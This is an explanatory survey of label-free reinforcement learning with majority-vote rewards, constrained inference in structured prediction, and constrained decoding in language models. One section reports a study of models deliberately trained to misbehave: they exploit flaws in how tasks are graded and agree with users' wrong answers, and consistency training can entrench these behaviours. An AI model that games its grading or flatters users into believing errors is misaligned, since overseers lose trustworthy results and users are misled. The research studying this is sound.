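Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem, all of them wrong. Two are "7" and the other 14 are all different. The vote picks 7, so two wrong answers are rewarded. The other 14 correctly get a reward of zero, so 87.5% of the rewards are correct. When the vote picks the right answer, every reward is correct. If the vote is right on 37% of problems and about 87% of the rewards on the rest are correct, then 92% of all rewards are correct.

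This figure makes the rewards look better than they are. On the imaginary problem, training encourages only two solutions, and both are wrong. The correct zeros help by discouraging 14 other wrong answers, but the model can't learn the right answer from them.

The high percentage also depends on the model's answers disagreeing with each other. As the model settles on 7, fewer of its answers correctly receive zero reward, and once all 16 answers are 7, every reward on that problem is wrong.

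### Why accuracy collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems, using either majority votes or an answer key to assign rewards. At first, the voting run was at least as accurate as the answer-key run. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' voting runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps. He and colleagues tried many settings, but even the most stable ones collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

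They also show how training strengthens whichever answer is ahead. Let p be the probability of the most common answer. If each round of training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 30% would rise to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real training moves only part of the way each time. Whether the answer is right makes no difference to the formula.

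This explains why errors become entrenched, but not why accuracy would collapse. The proof assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes, so accuracy should level off at that of the original votes. A larger fall requires the model to abandon some answers that were initially the most common. One possible cause is a shortcut that spreads across problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could answer "0" to every math problem and always agree with itself.

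Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons that a majority vote can be wrong. Sometimes the model's most probable answer is right but loses in a small sample, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. But if the model's most probable answer is wrong, a larger sample makes that answer more likely to win.

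So the model's starting accuracy matters a great deal. In experiments by He and colleagues, a base version of Qwen, trained only to predict text, collapsed by step 200. For a version that had already been trained on worked solutions, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. The base version of a Llama model collapsed by step 40.

Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. He et al. think that when there are few problems, the model memorizes its answers without changing its general behavior much. This may be why training on a small test, as Zuo et al. did, has worked better than training on a large collection of problems.

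Average accuracy can hide damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that majority rewards are reliable only while the majority answer is right. According to Gupta and Joshi, this study found that three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or rose. The average didn't fall because the models had become more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

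### When errors cancel out

He et al. chose 32 problems on which almost every majority vote was wrong, trained a model on those votes, and saw its accuracy improve on other tests. The formula can't explain this result, but Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

A training step usually combines many problems into a single change to the model. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem, so the effect of mistakes depends on how they combine. If 256 problems push the model in the same direction, their combined effect is 256 times the effect of one. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel, and the combined effect is only about 16 times as large, the square root of 256.

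To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured whether training on votes would change a model in the same direction as training on an answer key. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. After correcting for sampling noise, the score differed from 1 by less than the margin of error for all five models they tested.

They then introduced mistakes into correct rewards. Reversing 20% of them at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share, but choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way gave −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly in the wrong direction. Random errors in a reward therefore do far less harm than the same number of errors that follow a pattern. Similarly, the independent witnesses' agreement meant little when they all tended to make the same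 mistake.

Training on some problems can also correct the majority answer on others. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on the votes for other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Training on correct answers still gave better results by the end, raising the accuracy of the majority's answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% after training on votes. The mistakes at different steps were also slightly similar, averaging 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct changes. That makes little difference over 20 steps, but over hundreds of steps such errors might accumulate and contribute to a collapse.

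### Making bad behavior more consistent

If consistency training strengthens stable habits, it should also strengthen bad ones. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and made 108 versions trained to misbehave. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured how often each version misbehaved before and after.

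Five of the methods generate new training answers, for example by choosing the response in which the model is most confident or by asking it to improve a draft. The other two use pairs of prompts. One prompt asks a plain question, and the other adds something that tends to trigger the bad behavior, such as a user's mistaken opinion. These methods train the model to respond to both prompts in the same way.

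| Behavior the models had learned | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Harmful behavior that spreads from narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% |

The last row bears most directly on truthfulness. A user would propose a wrong answer to a math problem, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and ask if it was right. In three quarters of the runs, consistency training made the model more likely to agree.

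Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each behavior is. Models that exploited grading did so in many ways, so the behavior was easy to disrupt. Agreeing with the user followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, which persisted when the wording and sampling changed.

As a control, Africa and Mani also trained models on their own most probable answers, without comparing or selecting among alternatives. This reduced the exploitation of grading by 7.1 points but lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 0.7 points. Some of the improvement in the table therefore probably came from training models on their own text. The increase in agreement with users seems to come from the consistency methods themselves. One of these methods, asking models to improve their drafts, raised it by 7.8 points.

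Earlier researchers had used the paired prompts to make models less likely to defer to users. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually answered the plain questions honestly, so training spread the honesty to the other prompts. In their own experiment, the models' answers to plain questions often already showed the bad behavior, and training spread that instead.

These failures were artificial, and language models judged many of the results. The effect on agreement with users also depended on the starting model. Among the Llama models compared, it averaged 19.8 points for base versions and almost zero for versions already trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Ordinary chatbots go through similar training, so the risk may be greatest for developers who apply consistency methods before that stage.

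### Adding an outside check

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but tests its result. A model writes eight solutions to a math problem. Other software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and tries to prove the answer is right. If it succeeds, training rewards the solutions with that answer. If not, training slightly penalizes them and favors the more popular of the remaining answers.

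The table shows average scores across nine tests of math, coding and general ability.

| Model | Before training | Majority votes | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with an answer key. Its accuracy kept improving during training, while several methods without an outside check peaked and then declined.

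Chen and colleagues also tried a variant of JURY-RL that rewards the majority answer even when its proof fails. It scored 4 to 7 points below ordinary majority voting on the two Qwen models, and they conclude that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse. But by their own formula, the variant gives the same reward whether or not the proof succeeds, which makes it identical to ordinary majority voting. If two runs with the same reward can differ by 4 to 7 points, JURY-RL's lead of 2 to 3 points on those models could be partly luck.

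Only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct, mainly because the software sometimes mistranslated a problem into formal terms before trying to prove the answer. A proof shows only that an answer fits the formal version of the question, so it doesn't rule out a mistranslation.

Even a weak check can help if it is only one factor in choosing the answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a vote that gives more weight to solutions an external tool supports. Gupta and Joshi report that this method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, although only 25% to 39% of the tool's approvals were correct. Discarding every solution the tool rejected made the results worse.

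Developers can also obtain correct answers for some of the problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Correct answers are likely to help most on problems the model consistently gets wrong, because more votes will only confirm the mistake.

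## When does ruling out illegal combinations of labels make predictions more accurate?

If the truth always obeys a rule, ruling out combinations of labels that break it can't turn a completely correct prediction into a wrong one, and it often fixes mistakes. But it can also leave fewer individual labels correct. If the truth sometimes breaks the rule, a mild penalty may work better than a ban. A system can also satisfy every rule while getting the concepts in them wrong.

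### Labeling names and relations together

A program that reads the news might label each name as a person, place or organization, and each pair of names with a relation such as "works for". These labels depend on each other, because only a person can work for an organization. Researchers call the task of predicting such labels together *structured prediction*.

Roth and Yih's *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2004) trained one classifier for names and another for relations, and neither used the other's labels. For each sentence, a solver then chose the legal combination of labels with the lowest sum of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave each label. Minimizing this sum is equivalent to maximizing the product of the probabilities, so the solver picks the most probable legal combination. This method, called *constrained inference*,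 leaves the classifiers unchanged.

Checking every combination of labels would take too long. A sentence with five names has 20 ordered pairs of names, and with four possible labels for each name and six for each pair, there are nearly four quintillion combinations. Roth and Yih instead wrote the rules as linear equations, which standard software can solve quickly.

They tested the method on 1,437 sentences from news articles. In the table, precision is the share of reported relations that were right, and recall is the share of real relations that the system found.

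| Relation | Precision, separate classifiers | Precision, with constraints | Recall, separate classifiers | Recall, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located in | 43.0% | 59.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Works for | 51.6% | 72.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Organization based in | 84.9% | 90.1% | 36.1% | 36.3% |
| Lives in | 61.6% | 68.1% | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| Killed | 73.6% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.3% |

The constraints removed many false relations but also a few true ones, so recall fell slightly for three of the five relation types. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, improved for every type of relation and name.

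Without constraints, 5% to 25% of the correctly labeled relations had a wrong label on at least one of the two names. Constraints reduced this to zero because each relation in this task determines the types of both names, so a correct relation label allows only the correct name labels.

In another test, Roth and Yih told the system that each sentence described a killing and asked it to find who killed whom. The F1 score for that relation rose from 81.7% to 86.2%. Some of this gain came from the extra information, and the test was also easier because it left out sentences without a killing.

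### How a legal answer can be worse

Suppose a program reads "Sofia was born in Charlotte" and has to label the name "Charlotte" and its relation to Sofia. It gives "Charlotte" a 0.55 probability of being a person and 0.45 of being a place. It gives the relation "born in" a probability of 0.8 and no relation 0.2. The rule is that "born in" requires "Charlotte" to be a place. The table multiplies the probabilities of the two labels, which treats them as independent.

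| Name and relation | Original probability | With the illegal combination ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Person, born in | 0.44 | 0 |
| Place, born in | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Person, none | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Place, none | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The most probable combination, a person and "born in", is illegal. The legal combinations have a total probability of 0.56, so after the illegal ones are ruled out, the most probable of them, a place and "born in", has a probability of 0.36 / 0.56, or 64%. Constrained inference picks this combination, and both labels are correct.

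But if the sentence had been "Sofia was born in Charlotte's guest room", Charlotte would be a person and the right relation would be "none". With the same probabilities, the original answer would have had one right label, "person", and the legal answer would have had none. The program would have kept the wrong relation because it had a high probability, and changed the name's label to match.

This kind of loss should be less common than the gains if the model's probabilities are reasonable. If the right-hand column of the table gives the true frequencies, the original answer would get an average of 0.84 of the two labels right, and the legal answer would get 1.45.

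### What a true rule guarantees

Let Z be the total probability of the legal combinations. Ruling out the others divides the probability of each legal combination by Z. Z is at most 1, so if the true combination is always legal, its probability can't fall. In the guest room example, the probability of the true combination rose from 11% to 20%, even though the program's top choice became completely wrong.

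Enforcing a true rule also never changes a top choice that is right in every label, because that choice must be legal and was already more probable than every other legal combination. So the share of predictions that are right in every label can't fall. These guarantees require comparing whole combinations, so they don't extend to blocking a language model's tokens one at a time.

Ruling out illegal combinations lowers the logarithmic penalty by −ln Z, where Z is the total probability the model originally gave to legal combinations. The reduction is the same whichever legal combination is true, and in the example it is 0.58. If the model already gives almost no probability to illegal combinations, Z is close to 1 and the gain is close to zero.

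The Brier score has no such guarantee. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an illegal combination, 0.4 to a legal but wrong one, and 0.1 to the truth. Ruling out the illegal one and dividing the other two by their total changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. This doubles the probability of the truth but raises the total squared error from 1.22 to 1.28, because the model now gives 0.8 to a single wrong answer. Dividing by the total isn't the right repair for this score, just as it isn't for probabilities that don't add up to 1.

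Users often care most about how many individual labels are right. *Inference with Classifiers* (Punyakanok, 2005) proved that under certain conditions, constraints can't reduce that number. Experiments suggested that constraints can increase it even when those conditions aren't fully met.

### Should training include the constraints?

Roth and Yih trained their classifiers without the constraints and applied the constraints only when making predictions. The alternative is to apply the constraints during training too, and to correct the classifiers only when the best legal combination is wrong. *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output* (Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues, 2005) compared the two approaches and found that training with constraints is better when the individual labels are hard to predict separately, but that it may need many examples before it makes a noticeable difference.

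Chang, Rizzolo and Roth (2010), in *Integer Linear Programming in NLP*, a tutorial on these methods, give the limits on error behind this result. Leaving out a term for the level of confidence, the limits are

separate training: opt + √(d log m / m)

training with constraints: √((cd log m + c²d) / m).

Here m is the number of training examples, d is the number of input features, c is the number of labels in each combination, and opt is the lowest error rate that separate classifiers can reach. Training with constraints can remove this error, but it takes more data because it learns all the labels at once.

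Suppose there are 5 labels and 100 features, and opt is 0.1. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.40 for separate training and 0.84 for training with constraints. With a million examples, it is 0.14 for separate training and 0.10 for training with constraints. If opt is zero, separate training always has the lower limit. Real error rates may be far below these limits.

Punyakanok and colleagues' experiments on simulated data fit this pattern. Adding constraints only at prediction time worked better the easier the labels were to predict separately. The researchers also tested *semantic role labeling*, working out who did what to whom. In "I left my pearls to my daughter", the system has to identify the giver, the gift and the recipient. Adding constraints only at prediction time worked better here too, and the trade-off was clearer when the researchers made the task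 artificially harder.

Chang and colleagues report another experiment on the same task. Without constraints, simple classifiers that labeled each phrase separately scored 58.2, while two models that took neighboring labels into account scored 66.5 and 69.1. With constraints added at prediction time, the simple classifiers scored highest, at 74.5, and the other two models scored 71.9 and 73.9. A model trained with the constraints scored 69.8 and took about 180 times as long to train as the simple classifiers. The simple classifiers probably gained most because they had no other way to learn how the labels fit together.

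Adding constraints only at prediction time could widen the gap in error between a trained model and the best possible one, because the model wasn't trained with them. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Introducing Constraints at Inference Time on Generalization Error*, proved that this doesn't happen if you measure error with softmax cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty that most classifiers are trained on, but it can with some other measures.

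### When the truth sometimes breaks the rule

A rule that some correct answers break is called a *noisy constraint*. Chang and colleagues give the example of a program that splits citations into fields, with a rule that any four digits starting with 19 or 20 are a date. This rule is usually right, but it would mislabel the title of George Orwell's novel *1984*. If the rule is strict, the program will always make this error, no matter how highly the model scores the correct label.

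Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, worked out when a noisy constraint still helps. They compare two quantities:

- The *noise rate* is how often the true label is illegal.
- The model's *violation* is the probability that it gives to illegal labels, averaged over all inputs.

A *soft constraint* subtracts an amount μ from the scores of illegal labels, which divides their odds by e^μ. An infinite μ is a strict ban. Wang and colleagues proved that some positive μ improves the average logarithmic score if and only if the model's violation is greater than the noise rate.

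Suppose a model always gives illegal combinations of labels a total probability of 30%, but the true combination is illegal only 10% of the time. The best soft constraint divides the odds of an illegal combination by about 3.9, which lowers the total probability to 10%. The logarithmic penalty then falls by 0.25 when the true combination is legal and rises by 1.10 when it is illegal, so it falls by 0.12 on average. A strict ban would give the true combination a probability of zero in 10% of cases, which would make the average penalty infinite.

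If the model had given illegal labels a probability of only 5%, even the mildest soft constraint would have made the average score worse, because 5% would already have been lower than the rate at which the true labels break the rule.

When a rule has no exceptions, a strict ban is the best choice, and it helps whenever the model gives any probability to illegal labels.

In practice, developers have to estimate the noise rate from labeled examples. One method that Chang and colleagues describe sets the penalty's strength from the odds that the true labels obey the rule. In the example those odds are 9 to 1, so the method would divide the odds of illegal labels by 9. The best penalty divides them by only 3.9, because the model already prefers legal labels. Dividing by 9 would still improve the average score by 0.09.

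### Penalizing violations during training

As in the soft form of consistency training, a developer can also add a penalty for violations to the training objective, with a weight of ρ:

error + ρ × violation.

A popular version of the penalty is the *semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to legal labels. In the Charlotte example it is −ln 0.56, or 0.58, the same as the improvement from ruling out the illegal combination.

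The penalty helps by excluding models that often break the rule, which makes training less likely to select a model that fits the labeled examples by luck. Developers can measure violations on unlabeled data.

But the penalty can favor a less accurate model, even when the rule has no exceptions. Suppose training could produce either of two models, which give these probabilities on a typical input.

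| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Another legal label | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Illegal labels | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| True label, with illegal labels ruled out | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Model A gives the true label more probability than Model B does, so its error is lower (0.50 versus 0.55). But with ρ = 1, the totals are 0.90 for A and 0.65 for B, so training picks B. Model B breaks the rule less often only because it moves probability to another wrong answer. Wang and colleagues proved that the extra error from this bias is at most ρ times the gap between the most accurate model's violation and the lowest violation of any available model.

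The last row shows that the penalty and constrained inference can lead to opposite choices of model. Model A is far better once illegal labels are ruled out, because most of its mistakes were illegal labels. Training that penalizes violations would have rejected it. Wang and colleagues show that training with illegal labels strictly ruled out effectively subtracts the semantic loss from the ordinary logarithmic penalty, rather than adding it.

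Using both methods can still make sense when labeled data is scarce, but a strong penalty leaves less for constrained inference to correct. If the true labels break a rule 10% of the time and some available model never breaks it, setting ρ to 10 or more reduces the trained model's violation to 10% or less. By the earlier result, no soft constraint can then improve the model's average logarithmic score.

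Newer systems can reduce the problem by learning how labels fit together. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues, 2025) feeds the results of separate classifiers into a model that gives probabilities to whole combinations, so the model doesn't have to multiply the probabilities of "person" and "born in" as if the two were unrelated. The paper uses constraints both to train this model and to restrict its predictions.

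### Obeying the rules with the wrong concepts

In the examples so far, the training data included the right answer for every label. Some systems have to learn what intermediate labels mean from the rules. In a standard test, a neural network reads two images of handwritten digits and a program adds the digits. The training data includes the correct sum but not the two digits.

Suppose the training data contains only three kinds of pairs: images of 1 and 3 with the sum 4, images of 1 and 4 with the sum 5, and images of 2 and 3 with the sum 5. If the network reads each image separately as a number from 0 to 9, five ways of reading the digits fit all the data.

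| Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Sum given for 2 and 4 | Sum given for 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **6** | **3** |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Only the first row is right, but all five get a perfect training score and never break the rules of addition. They also give the right sum for 2 and 4, a pair that wasn't in the training data. The mistakes show up only on other pairs, such as 1 and 2.

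*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) calls such solutions *reasoning shortcuts*. In its driving example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time. But if developers reuse it in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive into a pedestrian.

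They trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network, and each suggests a remedy. In the digit example, including the pair 1 and 2 with its correct sum in the training data would leave only the correct reading, as would labeling a single image of a 1. Another remedy is to train on a second task with the same digits, such as multiplication. Requiring the correct product for 1 and 3 would leave two readings, and also requiring the correct product for 1 and 4 would leave only the correct one.

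The example assumes that the network reads each image separately. This design matters because a network that looks at both images together could read every pair with a sum of 5 as 0 and 5, even after training on every possible pair. Marconato and colleagues tested remedies of these kinds and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with.

Another approach is to accept that some shortcuts will remain and try to reveal them. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues train several versions of a model in a way that favors different interpretations of the concepts. If the versions in the digit example learned the five readings in the table, averaging their predictions would give an image of a 1 an equal chance of being 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The predicted sums would still look certain, but a developer could use the uncertainty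 about the digits to see which images to label.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a handful of labeled examples from the start. Its system compares each new image with these examples while it learns to satisfy the rules. The paper reports that the system learned the intended concepts much better than earlier methods did, on both digit puzzles and driving scenes.

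## What does constrained decoding do to a language model's choices?

Constrained decoding checks whether each token could lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to complete one. It can therefore make a model produce a valid answer that the model had given almost no probability. Researchers can correct this bias with extra computation, but the corrections haven't consistently made answers more accurate. Rules about what an output means have sometimes helped more, although they too tend to improve validity more than correctness.

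### How blocking works

Before the model writes anything, software turns the grammar or schema into a *state machine*, which lists the situations the output can be in and what may come next in each. Suppose a schema requires one numeric field, "quantity". After the colon, the machine allows a digit or a minus sign. After a digit, it allows another digit, a decimal point or the closing brace. Grammars with nested brackets also need a *stack*, a running list of the brackets still open.

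At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so they add up to 1 again. It then picks a token, and the machine moves to its next state.

In symbols, if the text so far is h and α(h) is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token t gets the new probability

q(t | h) = P(t | h) / α(h).

The software allows a token if at least one valid output could follow it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary compiler can't check this, because it is built to check finished programs.

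Testing tens of thousands of tokens at every step could be slow. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a system that works out in advance what each token requires of the parser's stack. The system can then find all the allowed tokens in a single pass through the stack, so the model generates text almost as fast as it does without constraints. The preparation saves time overall only if developers use the same grammar often enough.

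*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* notes that constrained decoding still produces invalid output if the model reaches its length limit before closing the last bracket.

### Blocking tokens or ruling out whole outputs

Suppose a program uses a model to identify the country a letter came from, and accepts only names on a short list. The list includes "Greece" and "United Kingdom" but not "Great Britain". The letter came from London, and the model gives most of its probability to "Great Britain".

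The model's first token is "Gre" with probability 0.9 and "United" with probability 0.1. After "Gre", it has only a 0.01 chance of finishing with a name on the list ("Greece"). After "United", it has a 0.9 chance of finishing with "United Kingdom".

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both | With token blocking | With invalid outputs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Gre" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
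| B: "United" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

Both tokens can lead to a valid answer, so blocking doesn't affect the first choice, and the model starts with "Gre" 90% of the time. The software forbids "Great Britain" only after that, so "Greece" is the only possible answer left. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will answer "Greece" every time.

The last column gives the model's own distribution over whole outputs, conditioned on validity:

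P(w | valid) = P(w) / Z, for every valid output w.

As in structured prediction, Z is the total probability of the valid outputs, which is 0.099 here.

The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs until a valid one appears. On average this takes 1/Z attempts, or about ten in the example, but it can take far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 satisfied the required grammar.

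In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues showed that blocking can make a real model worse at following instructions. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they used blocking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about as likely to start with 0 as with 1, and once it started with 0, the only string it could complete was 00000. The researchers designed this grammar to expose the problem, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

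### Feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α(h), the total probability of the allowed tokens at a given step, the *feasible mass*. Blocking divides by it at every step, so the probability of a whole valid output w becomes

P(w) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

In the letter example, both first tokens are allowed, so α₁ is 1. After "Gre", α₂ is 0.01, and the probability of "Greece" rises from 0.009 to 0.9. After "United", α₂ is 0.9, and the probability of "United Kingdom" rises only from 0.09 to 0.1. Conditioning on validity would have divided both original probabilities by 0.099.

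Since no α is above 1, blocking never makes a valid output less probable. But it can change which valid output is most probable, because it gives the biggest boost to outputs that the model was least likely to finish.

Reddy and colleagues measure the total distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For blocking, it equals the average of

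ln(1/α₁) + ln(1/α₂) + … + ln(1/αₙ)

over the outputs that blocking produces. They call this sum the *projection tax*. It grows whenever the model gives little probability to the tokens that the format requires.

The tax overstates the bias that blocking causes. In the letter example it is 4.16, but conditioning on validity would by itself shift the model's distribution by ln(1/0.099), or 2.31, which is the smallest shift possible for any method that guarantees validity. The remaining 1.84 comes from blocking tokens one at a time.

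A low feasible mass can leave the ranking of valid outputs unchanged. If every valid output has to begin with a brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.001, blocking all other first tokens multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor of 1,000.

A forced opening can change what the model writes next. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object that held only the answer. The model returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but the correct answer is 14. At the first few positions, the model gave almost no probability to the tokens that the format allowed. Better sampling probably wouldn't have fixed this, because every valid reply starts with the same forced tokens and leaves no room to work through the problem. Reddy and colleagues instead let the model write a free-form draft first.

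### Correcting the bias

An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then complete a valid output, and rescale the results. Park and colleagues call this chance *expected future grammaticality*, and it is 0.01 for "Gre" and 0.9 for "United". Blocking in effect sets it to 1 for every allowed token. Calculating it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, so practical methods estimate it or do without it.

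**Learning from earlier samples.** Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary blocking but records how much probability it blocks. After writing "Greece", it has recorded that only 0.01 of the probability after "Gre" was valid. On the next attempt, it gives "Gre" a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and "United" a weight of 0.1 × 1, so it starts with "United" 92% of the time. Longer outputs have many more branches to record, and on some problems ASAp had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

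Park and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B, another open model, on two sets of small programming problems. The programs in one set had to edit text, for example by turning "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", and those in the other had to calculate with four-bit numbers. The table shows totals of the results they list, with 2,000 samples for each problem.

| Problems | Correct with blocking | Correct with ASAp | Problems that both solved, on which ASAp was right more often |
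|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 41% | 29% | 4 of 12 |
| Four-bit numbers | 22% | 27% | 6 of 7 |

The two methods' results sometimes differed widely on single problems, in either direction. ASAp was right 1,588 times to blocking's 12 on one text problem, and 285 times to blocking's 1,526 on another.

Following the model's own probabilities helps only if the model favors correct answers among the valid ones. When it doesn't, the bias from blocking can by chance favor correct answers. Some of ASAp's losses may also have occurred because its correction was incomplete, since ASAp was still far from its target on several problems.

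When ASAp reaches a forbidden token, it goes back to the beginning of the output, whereas ordinary blocking goes back a single token. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposes going back part of the way, which is faster than starting over but matches the model's probabilities less accurately.

**Proposing replacements.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard method for sampling from distributions that are hard to calculate. Their program writes an output with blocking, then repeatedly proposes a replacement and accepts or rejects it. In the simplest version, it writes each replacement from scratch and multiplies the feasible masses of each output. If the replacement's product is larger, the program always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the replacement with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

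In the letter example, the program would always replace "Greece" with "United Kingdom", because 0.9 is larger than 0.01. It would accept the opposite change only one time in 90. After ten proposals, it would end on "United Kingdom" 66% of the time, up from 10% at the start. This requires generating ten extra outputs for each one it returns.

The practical test was *fuzzing*, in which a program searches for bugs by feeding software many varied inputs. With starting inputs from ordinary blocking, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code. With inputs from the best version of the new method, it reached 33.7%. This shows that the correction produced more useful variety, but not that it makes answers more accurate, because fuzzing inputs have no single right answer. Among the three versions of the method, those that matched the model's probabilities more closely reached fewer branches,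 though the differences were small.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) describes a program that writes ten outputs in parallel. At each step, the program adds one token to each output, with blocking, and multiplies that output's weight by the feasible mass. When a few outputs hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops the others.

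If the model made ten attempts at the letter question, about nine would start with "Gre" and one with "United". After the next token, each "Greece" would have a weight of 0.01 and the "United Kingdom" would have a weight of 0.9, or 91% of the total. But in 35% of runs, all ten attempts would start with "Gre", and reweighting can't recover an answer that none of them contains.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token, such as executing a half-written program. Loula and colleagues tested these parts separately. Their tasks included turning questions into database queries and translating descriptions of a robot stacking blocks into the robot's goal in a formal language.

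| Accuracy | No constraints | Blocking | Blocking with corrected weights | Full method, with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.1% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Robot's goal | 6.3% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 41.9% |

Correcting the bias raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the database queries but did not significantly change it on the goals. The large gain on the goals came from the extra checks and from copying the most promising outputs. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, beyond the computation needed to run ten outputs.

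In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues train a small model to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the state machine's position and the next token. Training takes 1,000 samples for each grammar, after which the correction adds almost no overhead. On the four-bit problems, the average output took 2.5 seconds with this method, compared with 3.0 for ordinary blocking and 16.6 for ASAp. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took 84 minutes to produce one sample. The new method's outputs matched the language model's own probabilities better than those from ordinary blocking on 12 of 14 grammars. Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct.

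### Rules about meaning

Most mistakes in computer programs don't break the language's grammar. When Mündler and colleagues had open models write TypeScript programs, only 6% of the errors that stopped the programs from compiling were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as using a number where the language requires text.

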